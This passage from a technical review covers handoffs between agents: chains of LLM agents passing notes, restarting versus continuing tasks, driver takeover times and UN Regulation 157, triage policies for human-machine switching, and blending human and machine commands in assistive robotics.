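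With $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ for the average marks in this order, the total loss splits into three parts:

$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R).$$

The drops between successive averages represent the effects of changing the agent, compressing the record once, and writing each note from the last one. For gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where its loss was largest, the averages were 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65. The three drops are therefore −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82, so 70% of the loss came from writing each note from the last one. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra.

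Choosing the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit of reading the full record, because an unlucky run with ordinary notes makes any alternative look better. Across all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol's total loss was only 0.64 marks, and letting the note-writers read the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

The notes failed mainly because their writers had not yet worked out the rules. A writer that can't understand a pattern within one life doesn't know which observations to pass on, so the next agent can't combine them with its own. Writers kept a correct fact from the previous note almost 90% of the time, but added a missing one only about 15% of the time. Asking them to list confirmed and open questions made little difference. Longer notes helped, and gpt-6.1-sol's average on the ten games rose from 1.65 to 3.83 marks with a 1,500-character limit.

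Changing the agent did no harm here, but every agent in a chain was a copy of the same model, and the record contained only screens and actions, without the players' reasoning. The result therefore doesn't contradict *The Handoff Tax*, in which a different model received a transcript full of the first model's reasoning. It does suggest passing on commands and results without the weak model's interpretations, an interface that Ganz and colleagues did not test.

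### When to restart and what to pass on

For the coding tasks in *The Handoff Tax*, restarting was usually the best way to escalate. With Claude, continuing from the full transcript solved fewer tasks and cost more than restarting. The other interfaces cost up to \$0.24 less than a restart, but their solve rates were 4 to 15 percentage points lower. If solving an issue is worth more than about \$2, restarting is the best option in both pairs. SWE-Router, described above, also restarts when it escalates.

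Restarting works well here because resetting the files is free and the strong model needs only 17 to 31 steps from the beginning. On the web-search tasks, earlier searches shortened Sol's part of the run from 33.4 steps to 30.4, but this saved less than it cost to read the transcript, so restarting was still cheaper. Continuing may be better if the first controller's progress would take a lot of time or money to repeat. For example, an experiment that took days to run might be worth continuing even if its record were misleading.

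Some work can't be restarted. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model finds an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. If a second model then took over and restarted the task, it could pay the invoice again. Even if it took over before the payment, the user's confirmation would rule out choosing a different invoice.

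At the handoff, their system writes a contract listing what is settled and what remains to be done, and fixes it before the new model proposes anything. The new model then has to present a complete plan, working on a copy of the environment where one is available. The system checks that the plan covers every open item and repeats nothing, and accepts the task as finished only when receipts from the real environment confirm it. Checking one action at a time could block a second payment, but wouldn't detect that the plan never sends the receipt.

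Deng and colleagues tested this on five sets of tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 simply took over, the average success rate was 58.9%. It rose to 62.1% with the contract, to 65.4% when the model also had to plan all the remaining work, and to 70.8% with the checks. GPT-5.5 alone reached 69.6%. The method depends on an accurate contract, and in an audit the contract missed 6 of 68 required changes. The checks blocked four of those cases, but in the other two the system wrongly reported the task as complete.

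Together, these studies favour giving different information to different models. A weaker or equally capable model should get the full transcript if it fits, or otherwise a summary written from the full record. A stronger model should get the original task, the current state of the world, a searchable log and anything it couldn't discover for itself, such as the user's later requirements or a payment already made. No study has tested this last combination as a whole, or compared providing a searchable log with providing no transcript at all.

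### Human receivers

All the receivers in these experiments were language models, but some of the findings should also apply to people. Broken code is a problem for people too, so the case for restarting from clean files is similar. A person also can't tell from the files alone that a test failed an hour ago or that a customer confirmed a choice, so lists of settled and unfinished items should help a human receiver, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

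The advice on transcripts is harder to apply to people. When *Handoff Debt* passed on full transcripts, the median first prompt was 87,000 characters, which would take a person roughly an hour to read. A searchable log avoids that, but people also need time to understand what is happening before they can act. Human-factors researchers study this problem as situation awareness.

People may also lose less than models when they pass on notes. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of people left messages for one another about an unfamiliar video game. Each person had only two lives, but the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Tessler's games started the same way for every player, so a message could simply describe a route. People can also play Liu's games, which would allow a direct comparison with models.

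None of these experiments tested whether a machine's transcript misleads a human expert the way Luna's seems to have misled Sol. Researchers could find out by giving one group of programmers half-finished code with the machine's transcript, a second group the same code without the transcript, and a third group the original files.

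## How people perform after they take control

A person who takes over may perform badly at first, even if the situation is undamaged and the record is accurate. Most switching models leave this out. In the basic forms of UCRL2-MC, SLTD and Flip-Team, the human's habits don't depend on when control last changed hands, so a driver who has just put down a phone steers exactly like one who has been driving for an hour. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues concede that this is a simplification, and research on plant operators and drivers suggests that the change in performance after a takeover is often too large to ignore.

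### Why watching is poor preparation for acting

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the basic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they can't automate. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process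 was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and the situation is likely to be unusual, so it requires more skill than routine work. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system whose authority varied by condition, and the system then failed. Under full automation, people had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively processing it.

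In a switching model, a person's policy can therefore depend on how long they have been back in control and how long the machine was in control before that. The state usually omits both durations.

### How long drivers take to respond

Driving provides the most measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest times came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

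Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and then fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. The table gives the model's predictions. In the baseline case, the automation allows the driver to look away from the road, and the driver is doing a visual task without holding anything. An audible request to take control comes in an urgent situation, typically with a collision less than 8 seconds away, and the driver doesn't have to consider other traffic. Each row changes one of these conditions.

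| Condition | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver has to monitor the road throughout | 1.62 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply, so the predicted takeover time for a driver who is holding a phone and has other traffic to consider is about 3.25 seconds. Lower urgency lengthens takeover times for a different reason than holding a phone does. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean that the driver couldn't have responded sooner.

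These averages probably understate the time a driver needs when a real request comes without warning. In the within-study comparisons, people responded one second faster to their second takeover than to their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. However, almost all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry, and only five used a real car, so the averages could also be too high.

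Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slower drivers are. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their data can't show how likely a crash is or how much notice would be safe. A sleeping driver's takeover time, for instance, may fall far outside the range these experiments measured.

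### A first response is not yet stable driving

Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, which many experiments define as a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. Neither action shows that the driver understands the traffic or can hold the car steady.

Fast responses can accompany worse driving. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Responding quickly may not cause the crashes, because an imminent collision both forces drivers to react fast and makes a crash more likely. Still, a designer can't judge a handoff by its takeover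 time alone.

The two reviews' findings on traffic also differ. In the 51 studies, takeover times were shorter in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found longer times when drivers had to take other vehicles into account. A busy road may keep drivers alert even when no other car restricts what they can do, so a single number for "takeover time in traffic" would hide the difference between these two measures.

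*Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how people drove after their first response. In a driving simulator, they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off, more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. A switching model that treated the human as fully competent after three seconds would be wrong for most of the first half-minute.

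### UN Regulation 157 as a handoff protocol

Regulators have turned some of this into fixed times. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between directions and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. When the system needs the driver to take over, it has to issue a *transition demand*:

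| Time since the demand began | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with sound or a warning the driver can feel, suspend other activities on the car's displays, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include one that the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, start a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop |

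During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over. The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

How early the demand begins depends on whether the system has advance information about the event. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must be able to complete the whole sequence and stop before reaching it. At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, and it needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore begin at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down during the transition. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, the demand must begin as soon as the system detects it.

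The system also has to check beforehand that the driver is available. It needs at least two independent signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver's seat belt is unfastened or the driver is out of the seat for more than a second.

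The driver can complete the takeover by holding the wheel and overriding the system's steering, braking or acceleration. If the system has demanded a takeover, the driver only has to take hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. These checks are stricter than those many experiments use to mark the end of takeover time, but they don't measure how well the person drives afterwards. The regulation forbids switching automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed, but it allows some time for adjustment by permitting a corrective steering function that gradually reduces its support.

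The times come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. The summaries of the first four supplements in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to them. Supplement 4, in force since 11 January 2026, restricts certain lane changes, according to the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that a further supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, concerns approval procedures and safety management.

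Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time but well below the 35 to 40 seconds drivers needed to stabilise their steering. The protocol mainly protects against a driver who doesn't respond, and less against one who responds promptly but then drives badly.

### Training the machine with switching in force

If people drive differently after taking over from a machine, the machine may need to adjust its driving before the handoff. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) allowed for this by training the machine together with a switching policy, which they call a *triage policy*.

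Their method uses the *options framework*. An option is a policy that can run for several steps, with a rule for when it ends. A higher-level policy picks an option, lets it run until it ends and then picks again. Here the two options are the human, whose policy the algorithm can't change, and the machine, whose policy it can. Neither needs a separate rule for ending, because the triage policy reconsiders the choice at every step. It compares the expected total cost of each controller $d$,

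$$Q(s,d)=c_c(d)+\sum_a\pi_d(a\mid s)\Big[c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

and picks the lower one, except for occasional random choices during training. Here $\pi_d$ is the controller's policy and $v(s')$ is the expected future cost under the triage policy. The control cost $c_c$ and the environment cost $c_e$ have the same meaning as before, but there is no switching cost.

Training has two stages. The first uses only records of the human driving alone, so an untrained machine never has to drive a real car. The algorithm reweights the recorded actions to estimate what the team would have done, which works only for actions the human sometimes took. The records also include no handoffs, because the human was driving alone.

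In the second stage, the human and machine drive together under the triage policy. The algorithm now has data on how the human drives after real switches, and it updates the machine's policy from the steps where the machine acts. If the human drives badly after a takeover, the expected cost of states that lead to such takeovers rises, and the machine can learn to avoid those states.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on a version of the three-lane road with drives of 20 steps and a view of the next six rows. The simulated human looks only one step ahead and mistakes some obstacles for clear road. The three scenarios differ in what each controller overlooks:

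| Scenario | Human overlooks | Machine overlooks | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cars | Grass | None |
| II | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| III | Grass always, and cars at the moment of a switch | Stones | 1 for the human |

In scenario I, the team had a lower cost than the human or the machine alone, and the machine acted on about 45% of the steps. In scenario II, which represents a person who wants to stay in charge, the machine's share fell to about 25%, and it acted mostly to get past dangerous spots. The team again did better than either alone.

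Scenario III breaks the assumption that human behavior is fixed. In a second team, trained for comparison, the machine's policy stayed fixed after the first stage while the triage policy went on learning. The two teams performed about equally in the first two scenarios, but the team with the adaptable machine did better in the third. In one example, a stone lies ahead in the middle lane and a car in the right lane. The fixed machine can't see the stone, so its team hands control to the human, who overlooks the car at that moment and drives into its cell. The other team keeps its adaptable machine in control.

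Both triage policies kept learning, so adjusting the timing of handoffs was evidently not enough to make up for a machine that couldn't adapt. But the triage policy also chooses a controller from the state of the road alone, without information about who acted last. When a car is nearby, it should keep a human who is already driving and avoid calling one who isn't, but it has to make the same choice in both cases. Adding the previous controller as an input might have narrowed the gap between the two teams.

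The results also depend on a lapse that lasts exactly one step and is the same every time. No real people took part, and the second stage of scenario III took 200,000 training drives, far more than any person could supply. The experiment does show that records of a person driving alone can be the wrong data for training that person's partner.

### Steps since the switch as part of the state

Straitouri and colleagues assume in their theory that the human's policy depends only on the current state, but their third scenario violates this assumption. They point out that adding information to the state can sometimes fix this. In this scenario, that information is the number of steps since the switch.

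Let $k$ be the number of steps for which the human has been driving without a break, with $k=0$ if the machine acted last. If people settle within $m$ steps, $k$ can stop counting at $m$. The expected cost of letting the human act is then

$$q_t(s,k,H)=c_c(H)+\sum_a p_H(a\mid s,k)\Big[c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',\min\{k+1,m\})\Big].$$

The recursion changes only in that the human's habits $p_H$ now depend on $k$, which goes up by one with each step of human driving and returns to zero when the machine acts. A separate switching cost can still cover the annoyance of being interrupted, but it no longer has to represent bad driving.

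A small example shows why this matters. A drive has five steps of empty road followed by five of heavy traffic. The machine costs 0 per step on the empty road and 4 in traffic. The human costs 1 per step anywhere, plus an extra 4 for each step of traffic that falls within the first three steps after taking over. A model with a flat switching cost $x$ ignores that extra cost and uses $x$ in its place:

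| Human takes over at | Cost in the flat-fee model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 8 + x | 8 |
| Step 4 | 7 + x | 11 |
| Step 5 | 6 + x | 14 |
| Step 6 | 5 + x | 17 |
| Never | 20 | 20 |

The best plan is to hand over at step 3, so that the driver has settled in by the time the traffic starts. The flat-fee model never produces this plan. If $x$ is below 15, the model hands over at step 6, and if $x$ is higher, it never hands over. Making the fee depend on the traffic when control switches doesn't solve the problem. With a fee of 0 on the empty road and 12 in traffic, the model would hand over at step 5, just before the traffic begins, at an actual cost of 14.

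Modeling takeover delay requires a second counter for the steps since the request. Until the driver responds, the machine keeps acting, as UN Regulation 157 requires, and at each step the driver responds with some probability. If the driver in the example always takes two steps, the system should send the request at step 1. If it waited until the traffic starts at step 6, the machine would drive for two steps of traffic and the human would drive unsettled for the remaining three. The total would be 23, which is worse than never sending a request.

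The counters only double the number of states in the example, because $k$ takes four values and replaces the entry for the previous controller, which took two. Collecting the data is harder. A thousand ten-step drives with one takeover each contain only a thousand first steps after a takeover, and the original driving simulator has almost 1,900 road states in which they could occur. A learner would have to assume that taking over affects driving in similar ways across many states, for example by making drivers miss the same share of obstacles everywhere.

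A counter for time since the switch also leaves out the other half of Bainbridge's argument, that people lose attention and skill while the machine is in control. Including this loss would require another entry for how long the machine was in control before the switch. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of that duration because many of the studies they reviewed didn't report how long the automation had been driving.

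### Whether training, warnings and longer segments are enough

A designer might reply that it is simpler to improve the handoff until the fixed-human assumption is nearly true. The evidence supports this more for some measures than for others.

Practice shortened takeover time by about a second, and being able to anticipate the request shortened it by about half a second. But a participant's second takeover often came in the same session as the first. A driver who has to take over only once a year gets little benefit from the previous takeover. The need for deliberate training therefore grows as automation improves and takeovers become rarer, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

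Adding sound or vibration to a visual takeover request helped most, shortening takeover time by about 1.4 seconds, although few studies made that comparison. Warnings that indicated where the hazard was had almost no effect on takeover time, though they may improve what the driver does next. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting less effort into new kinds of warning and more into preparing drivers and giving them enough time, for example with sensors that detect hazards further ahead. They also recommend banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

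The longer a person keeps control, the smaller the share of steps they spend settling in. In the example above, taking over in traffic adds 12 for the unsettled steps and saves 3 on each step the human drives, so it is worthwhile only if more than four steps of traffic remain. This favours a few long human segments over many short ones. A longer human segment doesn't help when the danger that prompted the takeover comes in the first few seconds, as with a stationary car ahead. Longer machine segments may also make the next takeover worse, because the driver has had more time to lose track of the road.

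Earlier notice addresses the problem more directly because it gives the driver time to adjust before the difficult part begins. The machine can give this notice only when it can predict that it will reach its limits. It can predict a motorway exit from the map, but not a load falling from a lorry, so in that case it has to handle the first seconds itself.

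## Blending human and machine commands instead of switching

A driver who has not been involved in the driving needs time to catch up, even with ample notice. Blending avoids this problem by keeping the human and the machine in control together. It is most common in *assistive teleoperation*, where a person steers a robot arm or a wheelchair with a joystick, a brain implant or another device, and a program adjusts the commands. A joystick may have only two axes while a robot arm has seven joints, so steering the arm without help is slow and tiring.

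### From a weighted average to a guess about the goal

The simplest form is *linear blending*. If $u_H$ is the human's command, $u_M$ the machine's and $\alpha$ the arbitration weight, the robot carries out

$$u=\alpha\,u_M+(1-\alpha)\,u_H,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Suppose the human commands 10 cm/s forward, and the machine commands 6 cm/s forward and 8 cm/s to the left. With $\alpha=0.25$, the arm moves forward at 9 cm/s and left at 2 cm/s.

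Switching is the special case in which $\alpha$ is always 0 or 1. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as blending with a step function, which jumps from one value to the other at a threshold. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) points out that many older methods also fit the formula. A robot that finishes a grasp by itself once it is close enough to the object has a weight that jumps from 0 to 1. A program that always pushes the arm gently away from obstacles has a constant weight between 0 and 1.

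To compute a useful command, the machine has to know what the user is trying to reach. If there is a cup and a bottle on the table, it has to infer the goal from the joystick. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people take a roughly efficient route. If the hand started at $S$ and is now at $U$, a simple version of their rule is

$$P(G\mid\text{path})\;\propto\;P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,C(S\to U)+C^*(U\to G)-C^*(S\to G)\,]\big),$$

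where $C$ is the cost of the path so far and $C^*$ the lowest possible cost between two points. The bracket is the cost of the detour that the user would have made if $G$ were the goal.

Suppose the hand starts 20 cm from the cup and 40 cm from the bottle. After moving 15 cm, it is 12 cm from the cup and 26 cm from the bottle. This route is 7 cm longer than the direct path to the cup, but only 1 cm longer than the direct path to the bottle. If both goals were equally likely at first and each extra centimetre lowers a goal's log-likelihood by 0.25, the bottle is now 82% likely to be the goal, even though the cup is closer.

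The machine then has to turn its confidence into a weight. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) suggest several measures of confidence. One is the probability itself, here 0.82. Another is $\max(0,1-d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 cm, this gives only 0.35. A designer also has to decide how strongly the weight should respond to confidence. *Timid* assistance keeps the weight small even when the machine is confident, and *aggressive* assistance makes it large even when the machine is unsure. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the weight should also depend on the machine's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

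Blending can stop a robot. If the human and machine give equal and opposite commands and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the commands cancel out. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always get the robot moving again by giving a different command, unless the machine directly opposes every possible command with exactly the weight that cancels it. The theorem guarantees only that the user can make the robot move, not that it will go where the user wants.

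### Two safe plans and one collision

Worse, blending can cause a collision, as averaging would in the ten-step drive. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a pillar 1 metre wide. If positions are measured in metres from the pillar's centre, with left as negative, the pillar spans −0.5 to 0.5. The human plans to pass at −1 and the machine at +1. Both plans are safe, but the blended path passes at $2\alpha-1$, which hits the pillar for every $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75. At lower weights the machine hardly helps, and at higher ones it overrides a human whose plan was already safe.

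Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that this failure occurs because linear blending treats the two plans as independent. The machine picks its single best path without considering the human's, and blending then averages the two. By then the machine has discarded the path on the left, which may have been almost as good as the one on the right.

His alternative keeps all the plausible paths and looks for the most probable *pair*. If $h$ is the human's path and $f$ the machine's, then, leaving out the other people whom his full model includes,

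$$p(h,f\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\psi(h,f)\;p(h\mid\text{data})\;p(f\mid\text{data}),\qquad \psi(h,f)=e^{-(h-f)^2/2\gamma}.$$

The function $\psi$ measures agreement and falls as the paths move apart. A small $\gamma$ ties the machine closely to the human.

Suppose that at the pillar the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing at +1 and 0.4 to passing at −0.8, each with a variance of 0.05, and that $\gamma$ is 0.2. The human's plan is still −1. The agreement term now makes the left path more than 1,800 times as likely as the right one, and the wheelchair passes safely at −0.84.

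That compromise is a linear blend of −1 and −0.8, with $\alpha=\gamma/(\gamma+\sigma^2)=0.8$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Trautman proved that linear blending is optimal when the human's and the machine's distributions each have a single peak. If either distribution has several peaks, blending the two highest peaks is generally not optimal, however one measures agreement. He also criticises systems that use the human's commands to infer a goal, plan a path to it, and average that path with the same commands, because this counts the same evidence twice.

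"Optimal" here means most probable under Trautman's own model, and he ran no experiments. He also concedes that linear blending does well when the two favourite plans lie close together. But the collision at the pillar follows from arithmetic alone, so it doesn't depend on his model.

Averaging the human's and the machine's commands is safe if both commands and every command between them are safe. Paths that pass the pillar on the same side, at −0.7 and −1.2, meet this condition, but paths on opposite sides don't. A robot can check the blended path for collisions before following it, and use one of the two original plans if the check fails. The check has to cover enough of the path ahead, because while the robot is far from the pillar, the next blended command is harmless even if the path leads to a collision.

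Another approach lets the human choose the side. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, compute the direction the machine would take towards each possible goal. If these directions form several separate clusters, the robot is at a *decision point*, and training rewards matching the human's command. If there is one cluster, training rewards matching the machine's command for the true goal, which is known after the run. The resulting method outperformed direct control in tests where all the users were simulated.

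Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, propose blending the human's command only with the machine's closest path. Their system learns from recorded behaviour which movements a user is likely to make next and uses the current command to choose among them. It then adjusts the path to avoid obstacles. They tested it with people using a keyboard and monkeys using brain implants, and report that it estimated intentions better than earlier methods.

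### Alternatives to averaging commands

*Hindsight optimisation* averages costs instead of commands. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state, here the user's goal, is hidden. Solving such a problem exactly is intractable, so they approximate it:

1. Estimate the probability $b(g)$ of each goal from the user's inputs so far.
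2. For each goal $g$ and possible command $u$, calculate $Q_g(s,u_H,u)$, the expected cost of carrying out $u$ now and finishing the task with the goal known.
3. Carry out the command with the lowest average cost, $\arg\min_u\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,u_H,u)$, and repeat.

Suppose one cup is to the left and another to the right. Moving left has a cost of 8 if the left cup is the goal and 14 if the right one is. These costs are swapped for moving right, and moving straight ahead has a cost of 9 either way. While both goals are equally likely, moving to either side has an average cost of 11, so the robot moves straight ahead. It turns left once the probability of the left cup exceeds 83%. A system that helps only after making a confident prediction would do nothing in the meantime. If a vase stood straight ahead, the cost of that move would include breaking it, and the robot would turn to one side.

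The approximation assumes that the goal becomes known after the next step, so it assigns no value to moving just to find out what the user wants.

In a user study, people finished faster and with less input than with a system that predicted a goal and then blended their commands with its own. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

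Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, use the term *policy shaping* for methods in which the human's command is an input to the machine and only the machine's output reaches the robot. Blending instead combines the two commands in parallel. They note that policy shaping avoids the problems of averaging but takes more computation, and that users have reported feeling less comfortable with it even when they performed better.

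Hindsight optimisation requires a model of how people steer towards a goal. Reddy and colleagues removed this requirement in 2018 with deep reinforcement learning. As Yousefi and colleagues describe it, the program receives the robot's state together with either the user's inferred goal or the raw joystick input, and learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards. It then picks the action closest to the user's among those whose value is within a set tolerance of the best. This tolerance plays the role of the arbitration weight. Suppose steering left, going straight and steering right are worth 10, 9 and 4, and the designer sets the tolerance to 2. If the user goes straight, the program does too, although steering left would be slightly better. If the user steers right, the program goes straight, because that is the closest acceptable action.

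Song and colleagues object that such methods usually need training data from long sessions with a person in the loop or from simulated users, and simulated users bring back assumptions about how people behave.

Diffusion models can correct a user's commands without a list of goals. They learn from demonstrations to turn random noise into plausible actions, removing a little noise at a time. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAPS* that *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) passes the user's actions through only part of this process. The program adds some noise to the user's command and the model removes it, which moves the command towards what the demonstrators did. The result stays close to the user's command if the program adds little noise, but keeps almost nothing of it if the program adds a lot.

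At the pillar, this should work better than averaging. Demonstrators pass on the left or the right but never go through the middle, so the model should correct a slightly noisy command to go left into a good path on the left. However, the correction is only as good as the demonstrations, and the model may keep pulling a user who wants to do something new back toward what the demonstrators did. Removing noise step by step is also slow for a robot that must react many times per second. For this reason, FlashBack, a 2025 system that Zhou and colleagues mention, uses a faster type of generative model.

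### Faster, but not always preferred

Early studies of assistance had conflicting results about what people want. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one in which users with a complex planning problem preferred to click on a goal and leave the rest to the robot. In another, users grasping objects preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people guide a robot to the farther of two objects, and varied how hard the task was, how aggressive the assistance was and whether the robot predicted the goal correctly. People preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks and were divided on easy ones. This explains the earlier results, because the robot saved a lot of time in the planning study and almost none in the grasping study.

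Wrong predictions make assistance unpleasant because the user has to counteract it. In the natural-gradient study, Oh and colleagues had 16 people fetch a cylinder with a simulated arm while avoiding a pole. They compared timid linear blending with a method that stretches the user's command in the direction the machine's policy favours near obstacles and goals, and changes it little elsewhere. The new method took 12.7 seconds on average, compared with 15.2 for linear blending. It also kept the arm slightly farther from the pole (7.4 cm compared with 6.6 cm), and its movements differed from the users' commands only about a third as much. With linear blending, users had to exaggerate their commands when the robot moved toward the wrong object with high confidence in its prediction. Oh and colleagues did not ask participants which method they liked.

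Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested what happens when the right goal isn't on the machine's list. Eighteen people used a robot arm in three ways: without help, with blending towards a fixed list of objects, and with blending towards whatever objects the arm's camera found (a system called VOSA). The machine's weight never exceeded 0.8. In one task, the target stood behind two other objects and was missing from the fixed list. The average ratings for that task, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

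| | Helpful | Fast | Trustworthy | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed list | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| VOSA | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The arm kept swinging between the two known objects, and one participant thought the task was impossible. Participants did significantly worse with the fixed list than without help, and none preferred it. The cause is the confidence score, which adds 0.3 times the agreement between the two commands to 0.7 times a term that approaches 1 as the hand nears an object. When the hand is right beside an object the user doesn't want, pushing directly away lowers that object's score only from 1.0 to 0.4. If the push points towards the other known object, the other object's score rises.

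Some people preferred unassisted control even when the assistance was correct. When people had to move two objects to new places, VOSA was significantly faster than unassisted control and needed less joystick input, but as many people preferred unassisted control as preferred VOSA. Three of the 18 participants preferred unassisted control on every task. These three gave unassisted control an average trust rating of 6.0 and the two forms of assistance 3.8 and 4.0, and they pushed the joystick harder than average throughout.

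### Takeover and blending compared on the same robot

Few studies compare switching and blending directly, but Zhou and colleagues did so in SAPS. The machine was $\pi_{0.5}$, a pretrained *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Such models often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. In SAPS, the machine has full control whenever the user leaves the joystick alone. When the user moves it, one of three rules sets the machine's weight:

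- *Takeover*: $\alpha=0$, so the human has full control.
- *Equal blending*: $\alpha=0.5$.
- *Agreement-based blending*: $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-6\cos\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two commands.

The agreement rule gives the machine 99.8% of the control when both commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles and 0.2% when they point in opposite directions. Fourteen people tried each method three times on each of two simulated tasks, including putting cups on plates. Thirteen people completed two tasks on a real arm, including taking a pen out of a cup. Workload is scored from 0 to 100, and times cover successful attempts only.

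| Method | Success, simulation | Workload | Success, real arm | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 8.3% | – | 8.3% | 44.8 s | – |
| Human alone | 44.0% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based | 75.0% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 36.2 |

In simulation, equal blending was no better than the human alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because one task required people to move directly against the machine for a long time, and at equal weights the two commands largely cancel out. The other two rules avoid this by giving the human nearly all the control when the commands oppose each other. On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the human alone.

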